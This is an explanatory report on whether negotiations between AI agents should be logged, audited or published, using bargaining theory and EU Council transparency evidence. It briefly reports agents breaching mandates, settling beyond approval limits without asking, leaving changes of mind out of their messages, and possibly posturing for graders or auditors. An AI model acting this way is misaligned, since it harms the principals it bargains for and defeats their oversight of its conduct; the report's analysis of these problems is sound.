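# Logging, Publishing or Keeping Confidential the Negotiations Between AI Agents

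## What is being decided when AI agents bargain for others

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on somebody's behalf without step-by-step supervision. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), a group of economists, treat such agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for the people behind them. When two agents negotiate, they mostly exchange text, and a computer can very cheaply store every offer and argument, the instructions each agent received, and sometimes even the reasoning an agent wrote out before it replied. Human bargaining seldom leaves such a full record. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to keep the record, who may read it, and when. A firm may want it to check that its agent followed instructions, and a competition authority may want it to look for collusion. The other side would also like to read it, for purposes the firm will object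 to.

### One negotiation in numbers

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a part from a supplier, and each has an AI agent bargain on its behalf. The supplier's agent may not accept less than $60 a unit, the manufacturer's agent may not pay more than $100, and neither knows the other's limit.

The supplier and the manufacturer are the *principals*, the parties for whom the agents bargain. A principal can be a person, a firm or a state. Each principal and its agent are together the other side's *counterparty*. Each principal's limit is its *reservation price*, the worst price it would still accept. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both principals better off than no deal, and the $40 between the limits is the *surplus*, the total gain from a deal.

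Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, write the same situation in symbols. A seller has a cost *c*, a buyer values the good at *v*, and they agree on a price *p* somewhere between. The seller gains *p − c* and the buyer gains *v − p*. The price cancels out when the two gains are added, leaving a surplus of *v − c*, which here is $40. At a price of $80 each side gains $20; at $95 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5. Haggling over the price can only divide the $40, or lose it if both agents hold out and the talks collapse. Real contracts also cover terms such as delivery dates and warranties, and bargainers can enlarge the surplus by trading one term against another, but a single price is enough for most of what follows.

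The limits are worth hiding. If the supplier's agent learned that the buyer would pay up to $100, it would have little reason to settle at $80. Yet the buyer's own agent must know the limit to tell when to walk away. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The shopper's agent needs to know the ceiling, but the seller's agent could exploit it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the effect of disclosing a limit in simulated negotiations. A careful rule-based agent captured on average 70% of the best gain open to it, and none once Liu added one sentence stating its limit. This result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because Liu scripted the counterparty to exploit the stated limit, which today's language models often fail to do.

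The *mandate* is the set of goals, limits and authority that a principal gives its agent. In Liu's simulations it has two thresholds, one for what the agent may accept alone and one that it must never cross. The manufacturer might tell its agent to accept anything up to $85, to ask first between $85 and $100, and to refuse anything higher. It might also forbid the agent to mention that stocks run out in three weeks, and it might change the limit halfway through. Commercial mandates have similar contents, and Britt's trade article on procurement software lists target prices, walk-away thresholds, risk tolerances and compliance rules.

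Agents do not always keep to their mandates. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* recounts a case from *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a set of experiments in which language models haggled over real consumer products. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sells for $1,000, and the agent closed at $900. The law has long dealt with wayward human agents, and Liu borrows its list of duties: loyalty to the principal, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candor and diligence. A good price is not evidence that an agent met these duties, because it can strike an acceptable deal after leaking a secret or skipping a required approval. A principal who sees only the contract will never find out.

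### What a record can contain, and who might read it

The *negotiation record* is the stored log of all this. For each turn of a negotiation, Liu's agents produce one message and one labelled action, such as proposing a price, accepting, sharing a document, asking the principal or escalating the dispute to someone more senior. A fuller record of the $60/$100 negotiation could hold:

- the mandate, with the time of every change to it;
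- the messages, offers and documents that passed between the two agents;
- the agent's questions to its principal, and the answers;
- the agent's report to its principal once the talks ended;
- the agent's written reasoning, where the system produces it and keeps it;
- the outside material the agent read, and which model it ran on.

Both sides already have the messages and offers. Only the manufacturer has its mandate, private questions and reasoning, and these records contain its $100 limit. If it published only the messages, this supplier would learn nothing new, though rival suppliers would learn a good deal. If it published the mandate, the supplier would learn the limit, which would matter even after signing because most supply contracts come up for renewal.

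How much a reader can check also depends on which parts of the record are kept. Suppose the buyer's agent needed approval to go above $85 but closed at $92 without asking. The messages would look ordinary, and a reader could discover the lapse only by comparing the mandate with the log of questions. If the manufacturer had lowered its ceiling from $100 to $90 during the talks, only a timestamped mandate would show that the agent had exceeded it.

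Agents' messages can also mislead by leaving out changes of mind. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 4,400 simulations at the software company Salesforce in which one or two persuasive agents posted arguments into a network of others. Fewer than 0.2% of the agents' messages acknowledged a change of mind, although separate probes found that their choices had shifted. The researchers concluded that auditing chat logs is not enough and that firms must also monitor the information that reaches their agents. The simulated networks resembled social media more than a bargaining table, so it is only a reasonable guess that agents negotiating for a buyer and a supplier would also leave such changes unstated.

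As for readers, five matter most.

The **principal** is the most obvious reader of the negotiation record, but may not read it. A busy purchasing manager, for example, may read only a two-line report from the agent. The **counterparty** can use what it reads against the principal, now or in the next round. An **auditor** is an independent examiner, appointed by the principal, a marketplace or the law, who reads the record without passing it on. A **regulator** can demand the record and impose penalties. The **public** includes journalists and citizens, but also competitors, the current supplier and every future counterparty.

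People who argue about "transparency" in negotiations often conflate three kinds of disclosure. If the supplier's agent sees the buyer's limit during the talks, the supplier gains an advantage. If a manager at the buyer's firm watches the offers as they come in, the supplier learns nothing new, but the buyer's agent is now being watched. If an auditor opens the file months after the signing, the supplier gains no advantage and nobody watches the agent during the talks, although an agent that expects the audit may behave differently because of it. Evidence about the effects of one kind of disclosure doesn't establish the effects of the others.

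### Three choices and five regimes

Deciding whether AI agents should negotiate in the open involves three choices: what goes into the record, who may read it, and when. Erdogan and colleagues use the term *information policy* for a rule about what to disclose, to whom, and in how much detail. They apply it to what agents know while bargaining. Timing matters more for a stored record because it outlasts the deal, and a figure that would wreck the talks if disclosed during them may be harmless five years later.

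Logging a negotiation is therefore separate from making it public. A firm can log everything and publish nothing, or it can publish the price it paid and keep no log of how its agent got there. In the second case, outsiders know the price but nobody has the means to check it. The main regimes differ as follows.

| Regime | Who may read the record | When | What becomes of the buyer's $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
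| No log | Nobody | Never | It vanishes with the session; nobody can later check the deal against it |
| Private log | The principal that keeps it | At any time | It stays inside the buyer's firm |
| Auditor-only access | The principal and an independent examiner | On a schedule, or after a complaint | The examiner can compare it with the price; the supplier cannot see it |
| Delayed disclosure | A small circle at first, then the public | After a fixed time or event | The supplier learns it late, ideally once it has stopped mattering |
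| Immediate publication | Everyone, the supplier included | During the talks or at signing | The supplier can hold out for $100, or start from there at renewal |

Different records from a single negotiation can be treated differently. The manufacturer could announce the price at signing, let an auditor see the mandate, and release the messages after five years. Neither side has sole control over what is kept or published, because each agent's operator can keep its own log. If the buyer deletes its log, the supplier still has its copy of the messages, and a supplier that publishes its log also publishes the buyer's messages. Any rule other than letting each side do as it likes requires an agreement between them or a law that binds both.

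Firms can buy private logging off the shelf. A June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) about the negotiation company Pactum includes a promise of "full auditability" to the buying firm that pays for the software. Suppliers and outsiders get no such offer. Examples from the bottom row are rarer, though in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace run by agents, colleagues could watch two of the four parallel markets on Slack.

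### Where AI agents bargain today

Purchasing departments have gone furthest in letting AI agents bargain for them. Walmart uses Pactum's software to negotiate smaller contracts for store equipment rather than goods for resale, and has held talks with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The subjects are fairly routine, such as the payment terms and price discounts that Procurement Magazine mentioned in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) also names Maersk and Vodafone, notes that the resulting terms are binding, and describes governance as still catching up.

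Most of the negotiating that these agents do was not done by anyone before. According to the June interview about Pactum, companies never negotiate with the great majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff. Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a startup that sells purchasing agents, says large firms tend to pay the invoiced price on purchases below about $50,000. In *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍 reports Keil's account from October 2026 of how the agents gain authority. At first a person approves every round. As trust grows, the customer lets the agent settle purchases of thousands of dollars alone, then tens and even hundreds of thousands, while specialists stay involved in the largest long-term contracts. Keil is selling the product, but the gradual pace he describes is consistent with MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, which finds that companies are not moving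 to autonomous negotiation overnight.

In most of these cases the agent faces a human supplier. The title of Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table* presents negotiation between two agents as a future development. Keelvar's *The Two-sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, a white paper from another vendor, reports that most of the company's customers already run autonomous sourcing and describes machine-to-machine negotiation as the endgame. So for now, the $60/$100 negotiation with an agent on each side is more common in research than in trade. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 such negotiations over supply contracts, and the agents reached agreement in 98.9%.

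Nobody can sit in on 2,000 simultaneous negotiations, so anyone who wants to check them must mostly do so afterwards, from whatever records the system kept. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the wider worry that existing institutions assume that human-speed oversight is enough, and that interactions between agents could outnumber those between people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

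Consumer agents shop more than they haggle. OpenAI's assistants, called dots, reached more ChatGPT subscribers on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a dot can notice a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a price cut on a television the user has already bought and start a refund request once the user approves. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that since November these agents have also been able to complete purchases for a limited number of American subscribers. Haggling between consumers' agents is still at the trial stage. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been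 consulting law firms about how to defend a client without crushing the other party before it lets its agents bargain for ordinary users.

As far as outsiders can tell, governments use AI to support negotiations but leave the negotiating itself to people. Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) says current systems can simulate negotiation scenarios and expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats in the short term. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour hackathon at which American diplomats built chatbots for negotiation training. Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev said in November 2026 that AI helps prepare for international talks, according to Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026).

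APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes Dmitriev describing the method, which is to ask the model what an agreement might look like and then ask how to make it better reflect Russia's position. APN could not tell whether the model was Russian, because Dmitriev had earlier talked about conversations with Grok, an American model. A diplomat who types a country's aims into a commercial chatbot may be creating a log of the negotiating mandate on a foreign company's servers before negotiations begin, without anyone having decided how that log should be handled.

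None of these accounts describes a state that lets its AI agent bargain with another state's agent and commit its own state to terms. Governments may not be doing this, or they may not be disclosing it. The AI Negotiation Forum, a network of practitioners and researchers, surveyed negotiators and diplomats on their use of AI in October and November 2026 and plans to discuss the findings in January 2027.

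## Why closed doors can help bargainers reach a deal

So far, the argument for secrecy has been that the manufacturer pays more if its $100 limit leaks to the supplier. Economists also argue that the manufacturer can be worse off if it watches its own agent, even when nothing leaks. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, calls the worry about leaks the "third-party rationale" for secrecy and the worry about the agent's incentives the "agency rationale".

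Seeing more of an agent's work can hurt a principal when the agent works for the principal's good opinion rather than under a contract that ties its pay to whatever the principal observes. This agency rationale is surprising, because a principal that sees more should be better able to reward good work. Prat notes that Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that, with such a contract, more information never hurts a principal whose only problem is getting the agent to do its job.

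Most of the models below compare two arrangements. In *open-door bargaining*, the principal or the public sees every offer as well as the result. In *closed-door bargaining*, they see only the result. The counterparty sees the offers either way.

### An agent that wants to look skilled

In *Career Concerns of Bargainers*, Fingleton and Raith (2005) imagine a buyer and a seller who each bargain through an agent. Some agents are better than others at finding out the other side's reservation price. Neither principal knows that price or how skilled its own agent is, and each agent wants its principal to think it is skilled.

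A skilled buyer's agent who has discovered that a supplier would accept $60 can bid just above $60, and would know to bid higher if the supplier's limit were $90. An unskilled agent can't tell which supplier it is facing, so it imitates a skilled one by bidding low on some occasions and high on others. With open doors, the manager sees the bids and may take a low one as a sign that the agent knows the supplier's limit. With closed doors, the manager sees only the price or the failure to agree, so a low bid in itself does nothing for the agent's reputation. Fingleton and Raith show that agents bargain more aggressively with open doors and that the outcome is less efficient. An earlier version of the paper, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, calls this behavior "posturing" and attributes the loss to delay and disagreement.

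Suppose the manufacturer's agent can settle at $80 for certain, which gives each side a gain of $20, or posture by holding out for $70. If the supplier gives in, the manufacturer gains $30 and the supplier $10, but if the talks collapse, both get nothing. If the chance of collapse is *q*, the manufacturer's expected gain from holding out is $30 × (1 − *q*), which is more than $20 only when *q* is below one third.

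| What the buyer's agent does | Chance of breakdown | Buyer's expected gain | Supplier's expected gain | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at $80 | 0% | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Holds out for $70 | 20% | $24 | $8 | $32 |
| Holds out for $70 | 50% | $15 | $5 | $20 |

At a 20% risk, the hard line earns the manufacturer an extra $4 and costs the supplier $12, so only the supplier has a reason to object to it. At a 50% risk, the manufacturer also loses, and an agent that cared only about its principal would take the $80. An agent that cares about its reputation may still hold out, because boldness looks like skill to the manager who is watching.

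The supplier's agent is under the same pressure. If both agents hold out, the talks might collapse 60% of the time, with the deals they do reach averaging $80. Each side then expects $8, so a firm that gains when only its own agent holds out can end up much worse off when both do.

This helps explain why Fingleton and Raith state firmly that closed doors leave more surplus to share, but write only that principals "may" prefer them. Both principals gain from closing both doors if the split stays roughly even. One principal could do better with its own door open, as long as the risk of breakdown is small and the other agent stays accommodating. The whole argument also assumes that principals can't measure their agents' skill more directly.

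### Seeing the choice or seeing how it turned out

Prat's model, which covers experts in general, helps identify which part of a record causes harm. An agent receives a private hint about the state of the world and chooses between two actions. The principal may see the action, its consequence or both.

Prat's worked example is easy to apply to bargaining. Suppose a supplier announces that $80 is its final offer. Half the time this is a bluff, and the buyer's agent should hold firm. Otherwise the agent should settle. Half of all agents are able, meaning they recognize every bluff, but when the supplier is serious they can only guess. The other half always guess. Nobody, including the agent itself, knows which kind a given agent is.

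If the manager learns only whether the choice was right, an agent does best to follow its hint. Able agents are then right 3/4 of the time and the others 1/2 of the time, so agents are right 5/8 of the time on average.

Now let the manager see the choice too. If agents went on following their hints, the manager would draw these conclusions about the chance that an agent is able:

- after holding firm, 2/3 if the supplier was bluffing and 1/2 if it was serious;
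- after settling, zero if the supplier was bluffing, because an able agent never misses a bluff, and 1/2 if it was serious.

Holding firm therefore never makes an agent look worse than settling would, and sometimes makes it look much better. Even an agent whose hint favors settling has every reason to hold firm, so agents will not keep following their hints honestly. In the outcomes that remain, every agent makes the same choice whatever its hint. That choice is right only half the time, and the manager can no longer learn from it which agents are able.

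Watching does harm in this example because one hint is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If able agents also recognized a serious supplier at least three times in four, they would follow their hints even when watched, and watching would do only good. Prat's general condition is that a principal should avoid seeing the agent's action only when the hints are *much* different in this way. Bargaining may well meet that condition wherever managers associate skill with toughness, but nobody can deduce this from the theory.

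Prat's evidence from real institutions is suggestive at best. American pension funds seem to have earned less than mutual funds, although professionals watched them more closely. Pension fund investors asked managers to explain their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The pattern fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

For a stored record, the timing of access matters most. The prospect of visible failure deters an agent from acting to impress observers, so a principal can more safely look at the agent's choices once it can also see how they turned out. Prat points to Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

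Before the talks, the manager may want to promise not to read the messages. But once the talks are over, reading them can only help the manager judge the agent, so the promise is hard to keep, especially if the log is on the manager's own server. An agent that expects the manager to break the promise will behave as if watched.

### Negotiators with a public behind them

In politics, the public often doubts its negotiators' loyalty more than their skill. *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (Stasavage 2004) models how this doubt leads to posturing. When a minister concedes a point in public, voters can't easily tell a sensible trade from a betrayal. Even a loyal minister may then refuse a good compromise, because a disloyal one would have accepted it. Closed doors remove this reason to posture, but they also let a minister whose aims differ from the public's accept terms the public would have rejected.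 Their appeal therefore depends on how much people trust the negotiator and how much harm a failed negotiation would do.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes negotiation at two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other at "Level I", and their constituents at home decide at "Level II" whether to accept the result. A side's *win-set* is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

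In the running example, the manufacturer's board would approve any price up to $100, and the supplier's board any price of $60 or more. News of the talks then gets out, critics inside the manufacturer object, and its board will now approve nothing above $75. This shrinks the range of possible deals to between $60 and $75, which favors the manufacturer because its agent can truthfully tell the supplier that the board would reject a higher price. But if the supplier's board also raises its minimum, to $80, no price is acceptable to both boards.

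Publicity tends to shrink win-sets, the range of deals each side could get approved at home, because it draws in people who would lose little if the talks failed. Putnam gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. For instance, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. Putnam also describes how Woodrow Wilson tried the opposite approach in 1919. Wilson toured the United States to enlarge the audience for the Versailles Treaty, hoping that involving more voters would bring more support, but he failed.

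Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favored the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. Publishing the record during the talks would have exposed both maneuvers and might have prevented a deal that Putnam thinks left every participant happier. Voters would also have learned that their own officials were enlisting foreigners against opponents at home. One could see this as statesmanship or as the sort of straying that closed doors permit in Stasavage's model, depending on what one thinks of the policies.

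### When an audience makes a bargainer stronger

Perry and Samuelson (1994), in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, find a result more favorable to the side with the audience. In their model, one of the two negotiators represents a group of constituents. Behind closed doors, the constituents vote only on the final agreement. With open doors, they can also see the talks and end them after the other side has rejected an offer.

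If the manufacturer's board has this power and its agent offers $70, the supplier's agent must consider how the board would react to a rejection. The board would learn something from it, which makes rejection more rewarding for the supplier (the *learning effect*). The board might also give up and walk away, which makes rejection more dangerous (the *termination effect*). Perry and Samuelson show that the termination effect is stronger, so the supplier rejects fewer offers, and the manufacturer's agent, knowing this, demands more. Watched agents also bargain harder in Fingleton and Raith's model, but they do it to impress the boss, not because the other side has become more willing to accept tough terms.

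Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a related tactic decades earlier. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. Paying $19,000 would now cost the buyer $24,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

A reputation can serve the same purpose as the bet. A union leader who has publicly promised the members $2 can't easily come back with less, and the employer knows it. But the members must learn both what the leader demanded and what the leader got, so the tactic doesn't work behind closed doors.

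Secrecy may suit both sides because it keeps either from tying its hands with a public commitment. If the manufacturer has publicly sworn to pay no more than $70 and the supplier to take no less than $90, they cannot reach a deal, and they lose a $40 surplus that both wanted. Schelling expects bargainers who fear this stalemate to try to agree on secrecy. A party with no audience of its own has a more selfish reason to want secrecy, since shutting out its opponent's audience weakens the opponent.

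Schelling also considers agents whose instructions are visible to the other side and very hard to change. If a buyer's directors authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000 and won't meet again for months, the agent has the same advantage as the buyer with the bet. So showing the other side a mandate can sometimes help. A manufacturer gives its surplus away if it reveals its true $100 limit, but it may capture most of that surplus if it reveals a binding instruction to stop at $70.

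### What the two sides lose by hiding their limits

Closing the door to managers and voters leaves another obstacle in place. The supplier and the manufacturer still don't know each other's limits, and each has a reason to misstate its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this alone can prevent worthwhile trades, however cleverly somebody designs the bargaining. They assume the following:

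- each side knows its own value for the good, and knows only the range in which the other's value lies;
- the two values are independent, any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap;
- both sides care only about their average gain in money, and neither takes part if it expects to lose;
- no outsider pays the two sides to trade.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a sale in every case where the buyer values the good more than the seller does, because both sides gain by misrepresenting what the good is worth to them. A supplier with a cost of $60 gains by acting as if its cost were higher, which loses some sales but raises the price on the rest. A buyer gains by understating its value in the same way. A procedure that produced every worthwhile sale would have to reward both sides for being honest, and the rewards needed would add up to more than the total gains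 from the trades.

The loss is easy to calculate when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Each side submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work, scaled to this range, the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33. A supplier with a cost of $60 therefore asks for $65. A manufacturer with a value of $100 offers $75, and they trade at $70. But a manufacturer with a value of $80 offers only $61.67, so there is no sale and a surplus of $20 is lost.

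In general, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure yields a higher average gain in this case. Seven of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gains.

The theorem depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an exception. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. Real contracts also have several terms, and Figueroa and Skreta's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) takes a step toward modeling them by extending the setting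 to two assets.

This doesn't justify publishing negotiations, because letting journalists read the offers doesn't make the supplier's stated cost any more believable to the manufacturer. Knowing each side's true limit would help, but if only one side reveals its limit, it will probably get a worse deal, as Liu's simulations showed. Records might help indirectly if they make a stated position harder to fake, as they do in Hagemann and Franchino's model.

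The theorem also covers negotiations through a trusted intermediary who hears both limits in confidence, because each side would misstate its limit to the intermediary. With AI agents, the intermediary could read the limits directly from the stored mandates, but principals who expected this would then have a reason to write false limits into the mandates.

### Which mechanisms carry over to AI agents

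People choose and shape an AI agent according to how its work looks, even though it has no career. Developers train models partly on graders' ratings of what the models write, and a purchasing department may pick a product after reading sample negotiations. If graders prefer transcripts in which the agent bargains aggressively, training will make aggressive bargaining more common, whether or not it wins better deals. This resembles Prat's model, where the agent's only reward is the principal's opinion of the agent.

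A human negotiator can relax once the door closes, but a trained model brings its habits to every negotiation, so keeping a particular one confidential may come too late to change how the model bargains. Agents may also behave differently when their instructions mention an observer, but only experiments can show how much.

For AI agents, Prat's advice applies first to grading. In a simulation, the developer sets the supplier's limit and so knows whether a "final offer" was a bluff. Graders with that knowledge can penalize an agent that held firm for show. They can't grade on price alone, because an agent can breach its mandate and still get a good price, so someone who knows the result still has to read the messages.

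Fingleton and Raith's mechanism seems weaker for AI agents. In their model, principals have to guess an agent's skill from its conduct, while a firm can run an AI agent through thousands of simulated negotiations and measure the results, even if simulated suppliers are an imperfect guide to real ones. The AI agent's vendor is more like the ambitious agent in the model, because it wants its contract renewed. If customers judge the product by reading logs, the vendor has a reason to tune it to look tough in them.

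Stasavage's worry about loyalty seems to apply almost unchanged to AI agents, because a principal can't directly inspect what an agent is disposed to do. For example, an agent supplied by a marketplace that earns a fee on every completed sale may settle too readily behind closed doors. The models of open and closed doors don't include an examiner who reads the messages afterwards, which would be easy to arrange for AI agents. Such an examiner could catch a disloyal agent without giving it an audience during the talks, though an agent trained to satisfy examiners might perform for them instead.

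Perry and Samuelson's advantage depends on a credible threat to walk away. A manager with too many talks to step in personally could make that threat with a standing rule that ends talks after the second rejected offer, provided that the supplier knows about the rule and believes it. Credibility is harder to establish with Schelling's fixed instructions. Embarrassment or fatigue won't make software exceed a $70 ceiling, but its owner can usually change the ceiling in seconds, and the supplier knows this. To gain Schelling's advantage, a firm would have to prove that it can't change the instructions during the talks.

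Putnam's model needs the least adaptation because the constituents are still human. A manager still answers to a board, and a minister to a parliament, even when an AI agent does the bargaining. *Negotiation as a Learning Process* describes how General Electric largely dropped the usual back-and-forth from its wage talks. Its proposed settlements were often generous, but union leaders could no longer show their members that they had won concessions, and long, expensive strikes followed. Two AI agents that settled on $80 within seconds could put a purchasing manager in a similar position. The price may be fair, but the manager would have no record of hard bargaining to show a boss.

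Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to any two parties that meet its conditions, including AI agents, however fast or clever they are. But today's agents may not bargain strategically enough for it to matter much, since those in Liang and Xu's simulations almost always reached agreement. If agents in real trade agree as often, confidentiality can save few additional deals, and a principal has more reason to worry about what its agent gave away to reach a deal than about failing to reach one.

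## What happened when human negotiations were opened

Much of the evidence on opening negotiations comes from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states bargain over EU laws. Its deliberations were almost entirely secret until the late 1990s. When The Guardian newspaper sued for access to documents in 1994, the Council argued that ministers often have to move from their positions, perhaps "abandoning their national instructions on a particular point", and would hesitate to do so if the public could later read those positions in the minutes. The defense, which Kleine quotes in a draft of *Negotiating with your mouth full*, failed. The Council put its decision records online in 1999, a 2001 regulation widened public access to its documents, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 led it to stream its debates on draft laws live. If the Council's argument was right, these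 steps should have made agreement harder.

### How a public record can expose a bluff

In *Transparency vs efficiency?*, Hagemann and Franchino (2016) argue that published records can make agreement easier. In their model, one government wants to amend a draft law that cannot pass without its support. A strong government will block the law if the others refuse the amendment, while a weak one will vote for the law anyway. The others can't tell which kind they face.

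Hagemann and Franchino leave the payoffs as letters, so the numbers here are only an illustration:

- The proposing government gains *a1* = 10 if the others accept its amendment. If the law passes without the amendment, a weak government still gains *r1* = 4.
- Drafting the amendment costs *d* = 1.
- A weak government that publicly poses as strong also pays *c*, a cost to its reputation.
- The other governments gain *r2* = 10 from the original law, *a2* = 6 from the amended one, and nothing if the law fails.

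A successful bluff leaves a weak government with 10 − 1 − *c*, while proposing nothing leaves it with 4. It gains from bluffing only if *c* is below *a1 − r1 − d*, here 5. A remark to reporters after a meeting might reduce the bluffer's payoff by 2. An entry in the official record reduces it by more, say 6, because other governments can look it up the next time.

How the others respond depends on how common weak governments are. If the chance of facing one is below *a2/r2*, or 60%, they do best to accept every publicly backed amendment, since calling a bluff is too risky. Suppose the chance is 80%. If every weak government bluffed, the others would refuse every amendment, and bluffing would no longer help. If none bluffed, the others would accept every amendment, and bluffing would help again. In the model's equilibrium, weak governments bluff 37.5% of the time and the others refuse half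 of the amendments. Sometimes the government they refuse was not bluffing, and the law fails.

| Cost of a public bluff | Chance that the government is weak | Negotiations with an amendment | Negotiations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (press remark) | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (press remark) | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 6 (official record) | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 6 (official record) | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Once the cost is 6, only strong governments propose amendments, and the others accept them because no government would take on that cost just to pretend to be strong. Raising the cost only to 4 also helps, cutting the failure rate in the second row from 10% to about 3%.

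The record prevents breakdowns only where bluffing is common enough to cause them. Where weak governments are rare, it removes the amendments they would have won by bluffing. Those governments end up with 4 instead of 7, so they have a reason to oppose the record even though it does the group no harm.

A bluffer in this model mainly loses credibility with other governments it will meet again, whereas the ministers in Stasavage's model worry about voters at home. This model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the governments will meet again. A manufacturer that swore $70 was its limit and then signed at $92 would lose credibility only with suppliers who could read both figures and expected to deal with it later.

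### What happened to the Council's laws

To see whether the model was plausible, Hagemann and Franchino examined the Council's legislation from 1999 to 2014 and interviewed 23 ministers and senior officials. The average time from proposal to adoption fell from 24 months in 1999–2004 to 22 in 2004–2009 and 17 in 2009–2014. The Council almost doubled in size over the same years, which one would expect to slow it down.

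Ministers also disagreed more often on the record. At least one government voted against or abstained on about 16% of laws in the first four years and close to 35% in the last four. Governments also more often added formal statements to the minutes to explain or criticize a decision. They did so for 24% of laws in 2009 and about 38% in 2013 and 2014.

The number of laws adopted each year varied but did not drop after the 2001 regulation. The clearest falls came after new members joined in 2004 and 2007 and after the Lisbon Treaty. The fall after the treaty lasted longest, which complicates Hagemann and Franchino's argument because the treaty also opened the Council's debates. They suggest the eurozone crisis as another possible cause, and one official they interviewed pointed to the European Parliament's new powers.

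None of the officials blamed the published records for fewer agreements. One had never seen talks break down over how they were minuted. Others said the records helped them prepare, because they could look up where each government stood and find likely allies. One described a more "diligent exchange of views" among representatives who knew they might have to explain their positions later.

Hagemann and Franchino don't present this as a strict test, because too much else changed. The EU institutions had also agreed to try to settle laws at the first reading, which shortens the process regardless of what the Council publishes. The average durations also leave out proposals that never became law, so they would not reflect a rise in permanent deadlock. The evidence makes it unlikely that publishing records did great damage, but it only weakly supports the idea that publishing them sped up lawmaking.

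This evidence also comes mostly from decisions that no single government could block. More than 85% of the laws needed only a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the population. An outvoted government can put its objection on record while the law still passes. Several officials thought a public record could make agreement harder when the rules require unanimity and the subject matters a great deal to a government. A contract between a supplier and a manufacturer always needs the consent of both, so in this respect it is more like the decisions that require unanimity.

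### Lunch without minutes

While the formal meetings became more open, ministers increasingly talked outside them. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024), the published version of Kleine's study, examines the informal, unminuted breaks in Council negotiations from 1990 to 2019. These breaks, especially lunches, became much more common, and ministers often used them to discuss controversial topics. Their use varied with reforms that made the Council more transparent and with governments' fears of hostile political mobilization at home, notably by Eurosceptics.

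Kleine describes how the lunches work. Each member state sends one person, usually the minister, who joins the responsible European Commissioner and a senior Council official. Staff can't listen from another room, there is little interpretation, and nobody circulates papers. The government chairing the Council usually chooses the topic beforehand with a Council official. The topic can be a draft law on that day's agenda, although the treaty requires the Council to meet in public when it deliberates on draft laws. Some Council officials are uneasy about discussing draft laws at lunch.

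In one of Kleine's examples, the chair of a 2013 meeting on farm policy interrupted the public session for lunch. When the session reopened, the chair announced that ministers had reached a compromise, without saying which governments had given way. Viewers could watch the debate and hear the terms of the deal, but they missed the bargaining. Alexander Stubb, then a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that after the Council decided to hold more public meetings, ministers made many of the main decisions over lunch.

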